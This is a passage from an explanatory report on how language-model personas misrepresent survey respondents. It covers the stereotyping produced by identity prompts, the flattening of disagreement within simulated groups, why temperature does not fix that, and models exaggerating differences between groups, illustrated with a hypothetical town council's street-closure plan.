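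This is probably the best evidence for the argument, but it has another explanation. A name doesn't make race the explicit subject of the prompt, so the model would be less likely to talk about race regardless of who wrote its training text.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested wording more systematically. They compared nine common kinds of persona prompt, combining three ways of giving the role with three ways of indicating the demographics. A prompt can address the model directly ("You are…"), tell it to think of a person, or present the traits as answers in an interview. It can use a plain label such as "a Hispanic woman", a form-like description such as "a person of gender 'female'", or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". Given these prompts, five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies for 15 combinations of race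 and gender.

The researchers looked for marked words, which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in a comparison group's. These are some of the most frequent marked words in the self-descriptions.

| Persona | Marked words |
|---|---|
| Black woman | strength, resilience, ancestors, justice |
| Hispanic man | proud, family, salsa, hombre |
| Middle Eastern man | hospitality, faith, ancient, muslim |
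| White man | outdoor, straightforward, stubble, beer |
| White nonbinary person | gender, pronouns, androgynous, fluid |

Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most stereotyped. Using names instead of explicit labels reduced the number of marked words in every model, as did the interview format. Both also mostly stopped the models from switching to other languages, which happened mainly with Hispanic personas. When prompted to think of a person with an explicit Hispanic label, one OLMo-2 model wrote nearly 99% of its self-descriptions in languages other than English, although the whole prompt was in English. When a surname replaced the label, all of them were in English. But names also introduced errors, as the models sometimes assumed that people with surnames common among Black Americans lived in France.

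Less stereotyped prose did not mean more accurate opinions. Lutz and colleagues also put 100 OpinionQA questions to the models and measured how far their answers were from those of the real groups. For the best model, the average distance was 0.14 whether the prompt used names or direct labels. Using labels in the interview format reduced it to 0.12. White personas were furthest from the real answers and Black personas closest, while Hispanic personas, among the most stereotyped in prose, were in between. A council that chose its prompt by survey accuracy alone could easily choose one that produces caricatures.

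Larger models did no better. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, two of the largest, used the most marked words and matched the survey worse than random answers would. Llama usually picked the majority opinion, but it put more than 99.9% of its probability on one option in 88% of cases, much as text-davinci-003 had.

A longer description of the person may help more than a change of format. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, distinguish answering as a member would from answering as outsiders believe a member would. They tested models with questions on which American partisans are known to see their own side and the other side differently. In one survey, Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of the Democratic Party differed by 1.63 points. Mistral-Small produced a gap of 0.05 when given only a list of demographic answers, and 1.02 when given a long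 life story in the form of an interview.

Here the labels made the simulated partisans far too mild, so a label doesn't always exaggerate. Language models wrote the fictional life stories, which can give a persona a coherent past but can't add anything that real Democrats told an interviewer.

### Measuring caricature

A caricature exaggerates the features that set its subject apart. Cheng and colleagues measure caricature in simulated text by two criteria, individuation and exaggeration. Individuation means that the text is recognisably different from what the model writes for an unspecified person. Exaggeration means that the persona's typical features displace the topic. Individuation alone is harmless, since groups sometimes do have different things to say.

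The method needs three sets of text from the same model. If the full prompt asks for a nonbinary person commenting on computers, the second prompt asks for "a person" commenting on computers, and the third asks for a nonbinary person with no topic. If a program can't distinguish the full-prompt texts from the "person" texts better than chance, there is no caricature.

If it can, the researchers measure exaggeration. They find the words that distinguish the persona-only texts from the topic-only texts, and use embeddings of those words to define a direction running from topic to persona. Each set of texts gets an average similarity to this direction. Then

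exaggeration = (*s* − *t*) / (*p* − *t*),

where *s* is the similarity for the full prompt, *t* for the topic alone and *p* for the persona alone. A score of 0 means the comments resemble anybody's comments on computers, and 1 means they resemble what the model writes about being nonbinary when it has no topic at all. If *t* is 0.1, *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.3, the score is 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4 with 15 personas. In simulated forum comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. Lutz and colleagues, using different models and a different method, later found three of these groups to be the most stereotyped. When the topic was computers and electronics, the simulated nonbinary people wrote about identity and activism, while the simulated person with no specified demographic wrote about computers.

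Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, education and relationships produced more caricature than divisive subjects like abortion, and the scores fell as the topic became more specific. This is probably because "health" gives the model little to write about, so it relies on the persona. The council would therefore do better to ask about closing the high street between ten and four than to ask for thoughts on transport.

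A low score does not rule out stereotypes, because the measure detects a persona displacing a topic and can miss a stereotype that leaves the topic in place. GPT-4's simulated women scored low, yet one of them, given no topic to discuss, described being extremely satisfied with a new vacuum cleaner. The measure also uses no human answers, so it can show that a model has written a caricature, but not how members of the group would have described themselves.

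### The charge that identity prompts essentialise

Wang and colleagues object that persona prompts almost inherently essentialise identity, meaning that they treat it as a fixed inner nature that explains what a group's members think and do. Such a prompt presents race or gender as what makes one respondent differ from another, and often includes no other information. The researchers report that GPT-4 opened replies with "Hey sis" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man.

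Researchers sometimes assign identities to a model only to get a wider range of answers, for instance when looking for possible harms of a new app. Wang and colleagues tested whether this requires race, gender, age or disability. They generated sets of 99 answers, each set using three identities of one kind, and compared the demographic sets with sets based on personality types, political leanings, star signs or short invented biographies ("i have a cat named george"). For every model, at least one of the alternatives gave as wide a range as the demographic labels. The invented biographies usually gave the widest, and for Wizard Vicuna star signs did well. Since star signs can also produce varied answers, variety from racial labels isn't evidence of what racial groups think unless someone checks it against people.

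*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 126 Americans with those GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 gave as personas with matching demographics. The six prompts included describing themselves and their average day. People of every race wrote mostly about work, family and everyday life. The models wrote about heritage, roots and resilience, and included an *abuela* (grandmother) for the Hispanic personas. The models' answers were also more cheerful. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, those for Hispanic personas scored 0.81, against 0.48 for the Hispanic participants. The stereotype is harder to notice because praise for someone's resilience is pleasant to read.

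Adding age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status to the prompt only partly reduced the difference between models and people. On a measure of how far each racial group's stories depart from the overall pattern, people scored 0.105, models given only race scored 0.453, and models given the full profile scored 0.314.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human participants read a neutral introduction about self-description, while the models read "You are a 32-year-old Black woman" or something similar. A person given that sentence might also have assumed that race was the point. This partly excuses the models, but it supports the criticism of the prompt. That criticism still applies to recent work. In *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), three models completed personality questionnaires as personas of stated race, and all three portrayed Asian men as more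 submissive than White men.

### Where identity matters and where it barely does

Sometimes a prompt should mention identity. If the council wants to know whether residents have faced discrimination in local shops, it has to ask the people who might have faced it. Mentioning race in that prompt does not essentialise anyone, because the question is about how others treat people of that race.

A model also has least to offer on this kind of question. A resident's answer is valuable because it draws on personal experience, which a persona doesn't have. Wang and colleagues therefore consider it most serious to replace people on questions like this, and their results on hardship suggest that the model would also exaggerate. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), which examines models as interviewees in qualitative research, compares the practice to disability simulation, in which designers try to step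 into disabled people's shoes. It recommends taking findings back to community members for review, but those members would then have to spend time correcting invented accounts of their lives, some of them distressing.

A resident's race should have little to do with their view on closing a street to cars, compared with whether they drive, where they live and how they get their shopping home. The strongest version of the claim that models essentialise groups implies that a racial label would still shape the answer, but for multiple-choice questions that is often untrue. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) gave two open models the traits of American respondents to the World Values Survey and compared more than 70,000 answers. Answers to most questions barely changed. But the traits brought no clear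 overall improvement, and the distortions disproportionately affected a few questions and underrepresented subgroups.

Free-text answers are riskier than tick-box ones because they give a persona room to bring up its heritage. The council can check for this by asking its question with and without the demographic label and comparing the reasons given. If the unlabelled personas write about parking and the Hispanic ones write about community traditions, the label has changed which topics the model raises.

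A difference can be accurate, however. Residents with impaired vision may care a lot about where the buses will stop and whether bicycles will use the emptied road. The model's answer might include either concern, or an apology for not being able to see the street. The council can only find out which concerns are real by asking those residents.

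## Why simulated members of a group agree too much

Suppose the town's 300 shopkeepers rate the high-street plan from 0 (terrible) to 100 (excellent). Half give it 10 and half give it 50, so the average is 30. The council then writes 300 persona prompts, and every simulated shopkeeper answers 30. The simulated average matches the real one, but the council can't see that half the shopkeepers are undecided and might support the plan if someone offered them a loading bay.

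This error, in which a simulated group disagrees less than the real one, is called flattening. Statisticians measure disagreement by the variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean, or by its square root, the standard deviation. The standard deviation is 20 points for the real shopkeepers and 0 for the simulated ones. Getting the mean wrong is a separate error. If the simulated shopkeepers had answered 25 and 65, their mean would be 15 points too high, but they would disagree as much as the real ones.

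On a yes-or-no question, the share of people who say yes determines both the average and the variance, so an error in one can't be separated from an error in the other. If 80% of real shopkeepers oppose the plan and all 300 simulated ones do, the average is wrong and the minority view is missing. Scales with many points therefore give clearer evidence of flattening.

### Good averages, too little spread

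American pollsters use a scale called the feeling thermometer, on which people rate groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 the age, race, income, party and other traits of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies and had it answer as each respondent 30 times. It rated 16 groups, including the two main parties, Muslims and immigrants.

Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, though that is a wide margin because people disagree so much on these ratings. The groups also ranked in largely the same order from coldest to warmest. But the simulated ratings varied much less than the human ones on some questions, especially those about racial and religious groups. Averaging 30 runs would have reduced the variation somewhat, so Bisbee and colleagues measured the spread from the first run alone.

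Researchers who use simulated answers to plan a real survey can recruit far too few people. Bisbee and colleagues considered a hypothetical survey to test whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other had grown since 2012. The number of people such a survey needs rises with the square of the standard deviation and falls with the square of the change it has to detect. The human data had a standard deviation of 31.4 points and a change of 7.8, while ChatGPT's data had a standard deviation of 16.1 and a change of 12.5. For a 99% chance of detecting the change, a researcher who trusted ChatGPT would recruit 33 people, but would need roughly 300 based on the human data. The narrow spread makes the sample 3.8 times too small, and the exaggerated change makes it a further 2.6 times too small.

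They also ran regressions, which estimate how much each trait goes with a warmer or colder rating when the other traits stay the same. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly between the simulated and the human data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. So about 15% of all the coefficients would have led a researcher to a significantly different and opposite conclusion. Flattening is one cause of these errors, and another is that ChatGPT exaggerated the gaps between some groups.

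ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, but newer models still have the problem. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared the spread of simulated and human answers in four public datasets. Bang and colleagues made a similar comparison within American parties, using newer models. The table gives the standard deviation of the simulated answers as a share of the human standard deviation.

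| Model | Among whom | Share of human spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | voters surveyed in 2016 | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | participants in 18 studies | 63% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | participants in a four-wave survey | 58% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | participants in 40 experiments | 49% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | members of the same party | 83–91% |
| Gemma-4-26B | members of the same party | 56–63% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | members of the same party | 41% |

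The first four rows come from Ahn and colleagues and cover people of all kinds, so differences between groups add to the spread. The last three measure only disagreement within a group. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the seven, did worst. It also answered all of a persona's questions together, while the two open models answered them separately, so its score may partly reflect the method.

GPT-3 is the exception, and it is the only model in the table without post-training. Its answers are the ones Argyle and colleagues published. The comparison uses only four questions, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the explanation below.

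Training a model on earlier survey answers partly corrects the excess agreement. In a preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that a model trained this way could rank new questions by how much they would divide people, though it still underestimated the division. A pollster could use it to pick the more contentious of two questions, but not to forecast how contentious either would be.

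### Which groups come out most alike

People also underestimate how much members of a group differ. Psychologists found decades ago that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Later studies suggested that this also depends on status, and that members of less powerful groups often see their own group as the more uniform one.

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, looked for the same pattern in ChatGPT. They had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts, each around 30 words long, about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. It wrote 500 texts about each group in each of 13 formats, such as biographies, self-introductions and horror stories. The researchers turned every text into an embedding and compared it with every other text about the same group in the same format.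 Two of the most similar stories about African American men both open "In a world divided by prejudice" and end with the hero inspiring others to embrace unity.

Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations of the similarity score. The figure was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time. The ranking was the same under six other measures of similarity. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations, and among White Americans gender made no difference.

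The experiment includes no human-written texts, so it can compare groups with each other but can't show how much variety any of them lost. It also tests stories about a group's members rather than survey answers given in their name. Small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can alter the pattern a good deal. Still, the experiment gives the council a reason not to assume that flattening affects all residents equally, though Wang and colleagues found it in every group they tested.

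### How training narrows a split

The simplest way for a simulation to lose a group's minority views is to give the most common answer every time. Suppose 60% of a group would say yes and the rest no. A program that guesses "yes" for every member is right 60% of the time. One that guesses "yes" for a random 60% of members and "no" for the rest is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Scoring a simulation by how many individual answers it gets right therefore rewards it for giving every member the same answer.

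Ahn and colleagues compared each model in their four datasets with a baseline that involves no simulation and gives every participant the average of the other participants' answers. The baseline was more accurate than the model in all four datasets.

Training a model to predict individual answers more accurately can make its distribution of answers less like the real group's. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, trained three open models on World Values Survey answers. Ordinary training raised the share of individual answers that Llama 3.1 got right from 37%, with persona prompts alone, to 48%. But it also raised the model's distance from the groups' real distributions from 0.266 to 0.288, and the same thing happened with the other two models. The researchers avoided this trade-off in Llama by giving each demographic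 trait its own small set of adjustable numbers, which kept its accuracy at 48% and reduced the distance to 0.172.

The way software chooses tokens from a model's probabilities can also make simulated members agree too much. If it always takes the most probable token, a model with a perfect 60/40 split will answer "yes" for every member of the group. Models still repeat themselves when the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments for comparing models with people, tested models repeatedly on the same questions using random drawing. GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as those of human participants, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38%, Gemma 4's 14% and Claude Opus's 10%. The probabilities in these models must therefore be too concentrated.

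Post-training is the main suspected cause of this excess agreement, and *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could happen. Raters tend to prefer familiar, easy-to-read text, so they tend to choose the more typical of two equally good replies. The model then learns to prefer typical replies, even though nobody intended to teach it that.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters behave this way using 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of human ratings. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The researchers calculated how probable each reply was under two models that had only been pre-trained. Under both models, the more probable replies had received higher helpfulness scores from raters.

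A short derivation shows what such a preference does to a split. Let *p* be the probability of an answer before feedback training and *q* the probability after it. Each answer earns a reward *r*. Developers look for the *q* that makes

Σ *q* · *r* − β · Σ *q* · log(*q*/*p*)

as large as possible, where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has drifted from where it started, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

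At the best *q*, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. That requires *r* − β log(*q*/*p*) to be the same for every answer, which rearranges to

*q* ∝ *p* · exp(*r*/β),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Now suppose that the answers are equally good and differ only in how typical they are, so that *r* = α log *p*, where α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Then exp(*r*/β) is *p* to the power α/β, and

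*q* ∝ *p*^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any preference for typical text makes the exponent γ greater than 1, which increases the ratio of large probabilities to small ones. With γ = 3, for example, a 60/40 split becomes about 77/23. The cubes of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.216 and 0.064, which are then scaled to add up to 1. As γ grows, the split approaches 100/0, the same result as always choosing the most likely answer.

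Smaller minorities shrink much more. If 150 of the town's 3,000 residents hold some view, cubing turns their 5% into about 1 in 6,900, and a simulated town of the same size will probably contain no one who holds it. Cubing changes every split except an exactly even one. In the earlier worked example, the split of 10, 20, 30 and 40% over four ordered options becomes 1, 8, 27 and 64%. The standard deviation falls from 1 option to about 0.68, and the average moves towards the fourth option.

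A power of 3 is plausible. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one yardstick model and 0.65 with the other, so a developer who set β at 0.3 would get a γ of about 3. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the model would only learn the raters' taste more precisely.

The derivation starts from *p*, the split in the pre-trained model, which may already be wrong about the town. It assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, and that a preference between whole replies, such as two jokes or two explanations, carries over to ticking a box in a survey. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that earlier experiments by Kirk and colleagues found that feedback training made models' output less varied, but that nobody has shown that it causes the narrow spread in simulated respondents. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found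 that output can also be more varied than the human original, depending on the model and the material. So typicality is a good explanation of how a split could narrow, but it doesn't predict how much it will narrow on any particular question.

### Why a higher temperature does not bring disagreement back

If training raises probabilities to a power, adjusting the temperature setting should undo it. At temperature *T*, software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they sum to 1. A temperature of 3 would turn the 77/23 split back into 60/40.

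This works in the example because there is only one question and γ is known. Real questions don't all need the same correction. Suppose a model gives 99.9% to one option on a question that really divides people 60/40. Restoring the true split would take a temperature of about 17, but that temperature would give 52/48 on the question that needed 3. The council would have to know the real answers already to choose a temperature for each question.

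Setting the temperature too high is harmful because it pushes the answers to every question towards an even split, whatever the group thinks. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out that changing the temperature therefore changes the average answer as well as the spread. Lowering the temperature made the simulated averages less accurate with every prompting method tested.

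Raising the temperature sometimes helps and sometimes makes little difference. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that higher temperatures brought a Qwen model's decisions closer to the human spread in a classic experiment about ordering stock. But *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared three temperatures and found nearly the same averages and spreads in the synthetic answers. In *B-score* (2025), GPT-4o still favored 7 when asked for a random digit at a temperature of 1.5, picking it about 40% of the time instead of the 10% expected from a fair draw. Some newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, accept only the default temperature, according to *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026).

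Even a perfectly chosen temperature would produce the wrong kind of disagreement. Suppose 60 of 100 real shopkeepers firmly support a plan and 40 firmly oppose it, while each of 100 simulated shopkeepers says yes with a probability of 60%. Both groups split about 60/40. If they are asked again a week later, the real shopkeepers give the same answers, but on average 48 of the simulated ones change sides. The simulated shopkeepers all have the same probability of saying yes, so they differ only by chance and don't reproduce the two camps in the real group.

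Bang and colleagues used a survey that had put the same questions to the same people ten days apart. The human respondents moved from one side of the scale to the other in 8.1% of cases. The researchers then simulated the survey with Qwen and tried the usual ways of adding variety: a higher temperature, an instruction that real people hold mixed views, and longer backstories. With these methods, the simulated respondents changed sides in 15% to 18% of cases. A council that surveyed them before and after a public meeting could mistake this instability for an effect of the meeting.

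Adding noise by raising the temperature also distorts how a simulated person's answers to different questions relate to each other. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested three models, and in all of them, temperatures above the default moved the correlations between questionnaires further from those in human data.

Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each persona lasting peculiarities, such as being noticeably more liberal on taxes than most people with similar politics. The simulated respondents then changed sides in 7.4% of cases, which does create two camps within the group. But they assigned the peculiarities at random, so the method produces a plausible amount of stable disagreement without any information about who actually disagrees.

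### Describing a group instead of playing its members

A model may be able to describe how a group's opinions are split much more accurately than it can reproduce that split when answering as group members. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, first demonstrated this with a biased coin. They told models the probability of heads, then asked for a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to heads and tails were far from those stated in the prompt. The results were much closer when the researchers asked for a run of 30 flips or for the percentages themselves.

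They then did the same with survey questions, for groups such as Democrats, women and people in particular countries, and with new ratings of how likely people were to read certain books. They measured error as the share of people who would have to change their answer for the model's distribution to match the real one. For example, the error between a 60/40 split and a 77/23 split is 0.17. These are the results for GPT-4.

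| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 states the percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4 writes 30 answers in a row | 0.278 |
| GPT-4's probabilities for each answer letter | 0.550 |
| The same probabilities, adjusted by temperature | 0.273 |
| Baseline: every option equally likely | 0.363 |
| Baseline: everyone gives the group's commonest answer | 0.712 |

The probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer letters predicted the group's opinions less accurately than assuming that its members were spread evenly across the answers. Older studies that read opinions from such probabilities therefore probably underestimated what the models had learned. Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's error, so it can be a remedy when estimating a single group's overall results. It barely helped Llama 3, whose error fell from 0.495 to 0.469.

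Every model's errors were higher, by 9% to 44%, when it wrote out 30 answers than when it stated percentages. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because even 30 draws from the correct distribution would be off by 0.115 on average by chance.

An error of 0.229 is still large, since nearly a quarter of the group would have to change their answers. Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate how various groups would answer. On the questions that both people and models attempted, the people's error was 0.250 and GPT-4's was 0.204. The researchers were not reassured by GPT-4's lower error, pointing out that nobody would base a social survey on participants' guesses about what others think.

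Zhang and colleagues offer a possible reason why models state a split in opinion more easily than they produce one. A model asked for one opinion tends to give the most typical opinion. They suggest that sharpening still happens when the model is asked how opinions divide, but the model then tends to give the most typical account of the split, which includes the minority.

Their method, verbalised sampling, uses this to simulate individuals. The prompt asks for several possible replies, each with a probability, and software picks one at random. In creative writing, the output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as with a direct request. The researchers also tested the method with recorded conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give money to a children's charity. Models played the person being asked. With verbalised sampling, the spread of simulated donations was closer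 to the real one, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model trained on such conversations. More capable models improved more. The simulated people still used more complicated language than the real ones.

Asking for probabilities may not be what increases variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalised sampling produced about as much variety as asking for many answers at once, and sometimes less. Variety also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If a model wrongly estimates that 95% of shopkeepers oppose the plan, drawing from its stated probabilities will reproduce the error. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* compared asking Claude Haiku 4.5 for probabilities with asking it to commit to an answer. The probabilities matched real respondents better on four sets of questions and considerably worse on a fifth.

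Since September 2026, several companies have sold "decision models", which return a probability for every point on a rating scale and write no text. *Probable but Not Valid* tested fourteen of them as stand-ins for 100 Lithuanian employees. The probabilities, averaged over the employees, matched the real shares of answers much better than single answers did. Each single answer was the average rating implied by a simulated employee's probabilities, rounded to the nearest point on the scale, which discards the spread. For example, if the probabilities for the four points on a scale are 1, 8, 27 and 64%, the average is 3.54 and the recorded answer is 4. Every other simulated employee with similar probabilities also gets a 4.

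A list of percentages leaves out how people's answers to different questions are correlated. In the same test, 33 of 47 ordinary language models reproduced these correlations better than any decision model. If the council gets one distribution for closing the street and another for raising parking charges, and draws from each separately, a simulated shopkeeper's two answers will be unrelated, even though a real shopkeeper who depends on passing trade will probably oppose both.

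Even when simulated answers vary as much as real ones, the views may be assigned to the wrong people. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained on participants' earlier answers. The training raised the spread of its predictions from 63% of the human level to 93%. But its already weak ability to predict how a particular participant would differ from the average on a particular question fell by more than half, so the differences between simulated participants mostly didn't match those between the real ones.

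## Why simulated groups differ too much from each other

Some researchers warn that language models flatten groups by understating how much their members disagree, while others say that models exaggerate the differences between groups' average opinions. Both can be right, because these are separate quantities and a model can get both wrong on the same question. Over-determination means treating a trait such as party or race as a stronger influence on opinions than it is.

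### How one model can make both errors

Suppose half the town's adults drive and half don't. 60% of non-drivers and 40% of drivers support closing the high street, so the town is evenly split. The council's model puts support at 95% among non-drivers and 5% among drivers. Overall support in the simulation is still 50%, so a council that checks only that figure will miss the error.

An identity that holds for any set of groups separates the two errors:

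total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the groups' averages,

where larger groups count for more in both terms. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, a group in which a share *p* says yes has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*).

| | Real town | Simulated town |
|---|---|---|
| Support among non-drivers and drivers | 60% and 40% | 95% and 5% |
| Topline | 50% | 50% |
| Variance within groups | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
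| Variance between groups | 0.01 | 0.2025 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share explained by driving | 4% | 81% |

The between-group figures are 0.1² and 0.45², because each group's average is 10 points from the town's in reality and 45 points in the simulation. The last row divides each by the total to give the share that statisticians write as η² (eta squared). Someone who guesses residents' views from whether they drive would be right 60% of the time in the real town and 95% of the time in the simulated one.

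If a simulation gets the overall split on a yes-or-no question right, it also gets the total variance right, so a wider gap between groups has to come with less disagreement within them. Sharpening does both. If it turns the non-drivers' 60/40 split into 77/23, it turns the drivers' 40/60 into 23/77. On a scale with more points, the gap between groups and the disagreement within them can change separately. If the members of each group become more alike while the group averages stay the same, driving explains a larger share of the variance.

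### How much traits explain in real and simulated answers

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured over-determination using 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and 16 from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries. For each question, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models received the demographic profiles of about 100 real respondents. They either picked one answer for each person or gave a probability for every option.

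The stereotyping index is η² for the model minus η² for real people. An index of 0 means that a trait explains as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones, and the town in the example would score 0.77. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' real answers on whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, but 60–69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers and up to 67% in simulated ones. Across seven political categories, the share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24%.

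These are the most striking cases. The median index on the American questions was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and the prompt. Small samples may account for some of the median, because Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full surveys and the models' figures from about 100 profiles per question. When 100 people fall into seven categories, chance alone makes the categories appear to explain about 6% of the variance, which is too little to account for the 67%.

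Sonnet over-determined more than the smaller Haiku. Asking for probabilities didn't reduce over-determination either, although it generally gives a better picture of how a group splits. Sonnet's median index on the American questions was 0.104 with probabilities and 0.081 with single answers.

A campaign that relied on Sonnet to choose its audience would often choose badly. The simulated gap between the two most extreme groups was typically 2.3 times the real gap on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. Sonnet also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% and 72% of cases, respectively. Small samples inflate these figures too, because comparing extremes picks out chance differences. On one question, about whether the government or people themselves should be responsible for providing for everyone, real answers differed by less than 5 points between education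 levels, while simulated answers differed by 74.

### Why over-determination does not rule out flattening

Wang and colleagues, who raised the common worry that models flatten groups, were mostly concerned with the loss of variety within a group. Chen and colleagues use "flatten" to mean reducing the differences between groups, and they present their result as the opposite. A high η² is no evidence against Wang and colleagues, because η² rises when disagreement within groups shrinks.

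A rough calculation suggests that, on the question about men and women, the simulated political groups moved further apart and the variance within them also shrank. The ratio of between-group to within-group variance is the explained share divided by the unexplained share. It is 10/90 for real people and at least 60/40 for the models, which is at least 13.5 times as high. If the groups moved apart by the typical factor of 2.3, the variance between them grew by a factor of 2.3², or about 5.3. To account for the rest of the increase, the variance within groups would have fallen to about 40% of its real level.

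Bang and colleagues measured both the gap between parties and the spread within them. In their survey on 14 policy questions, GPT-6.1-Sol put Democrats and Republicans 2.2 times as far apart as they really were, and its spread within each party was only 41% of the real one. Party explained 7.6 times as much of the variance in the simulated answers as in the real ones. These numbers are consistent with party explaining roughly 10% of the variance in the real answers and about 76% in the simulated ones. Starting from 10%, the wider gap alone would have raised the share to 36%, and the reduced spread alone would have raised it to 40%.

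The same analysis can be applied to a whole persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, giving each one 31 traits, including age, country and personal values. It checked how well those traits predicted answers to 15 other questions. The table sets the variance of the real answers at 1.

| | Predicted by the traits | Not predicted | Total |
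|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

GPT-5-mini's answers vary much less than people's, yet the persona accounts for more than twice as much variance. On whether children should learn obedience, each model's answers varied more because of the persona than people's answers varied in total.

People also answer carelessly or change their minds, and no list of traits can predict that. This lowers the human figure, but not enough to explain the gap with the models. Even if half of the variance in real answers were noise of this kind, the traits would explain about 38% of the rest, compared with 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

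Sometimes a simulation loses so much variety that its groups can't differ more than the real ones do. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), silicon samples kept on average 24% of the standard deviation in World Values Survey answers, which is about 6% of the variance. If a trait explains 10% of the real variance, groups defined by that trait would differ less in the simulation than in reality, even if the trait determined every simulated answer.

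### Which differences the models exaggerate

In American data, the exaggerated differences between simulated groups usually come from party. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compares models with more than 17,000 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, on 30 policy questions. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its abstract counts 18 models while its main results table lists 30. It estimates how much each trait affected real and simulated answers, and finds that the models relied heavily on party for every issue. It also uses all the answers to place people on one left-right scale. Of the 27 models in that analysis, 26 put the parties too far apart, GPT-5-mini by 94% and Gemini 2.0 Flash by 269%.

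Much of this was not visible in the overall results. GPT-3.5's estimates of support were off by an average of 10 points for all respondents together, but by 18 points for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. The overall error was smaller because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, as they do in the town.

Models also exaggerate differences between groups defined by traits other than party. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) found that GPT-4o's simulated men favoured the Republicans by 47.6 points in the 2020 US election, when the real margin was 2 points. Pew's researchers found exaggerated gaps between subgroups even with digital twins.

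Leaving party out of the persona doesn't reliably correct the exaggeration. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) simulated social media users with GPT-4o-mini. With full personas, the simulated users gave responses that were much warmer towards their own party than the other, and the gap was larger than in survey data. Removing enough of the persona made the gap smaller than in the survey.

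GPT-4o-mini exaggerated differences by party and gender, but on average not those by race or religion. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* measured the share of each group's members who would have to change their answer for the group to match the general public. The model raised the average share from 7% to 13% for party and from 4% to 7% for gender. It left race at 8% and religion at about 9%, although these two divided real Americans most. The worry that models wash out differences between groups is sometimes justified too. On one question about job worries, 23% of real Hispanic respondents would have had to change their answer, but the simulated Hispanic respondents' answers were identical to the simulated public's.

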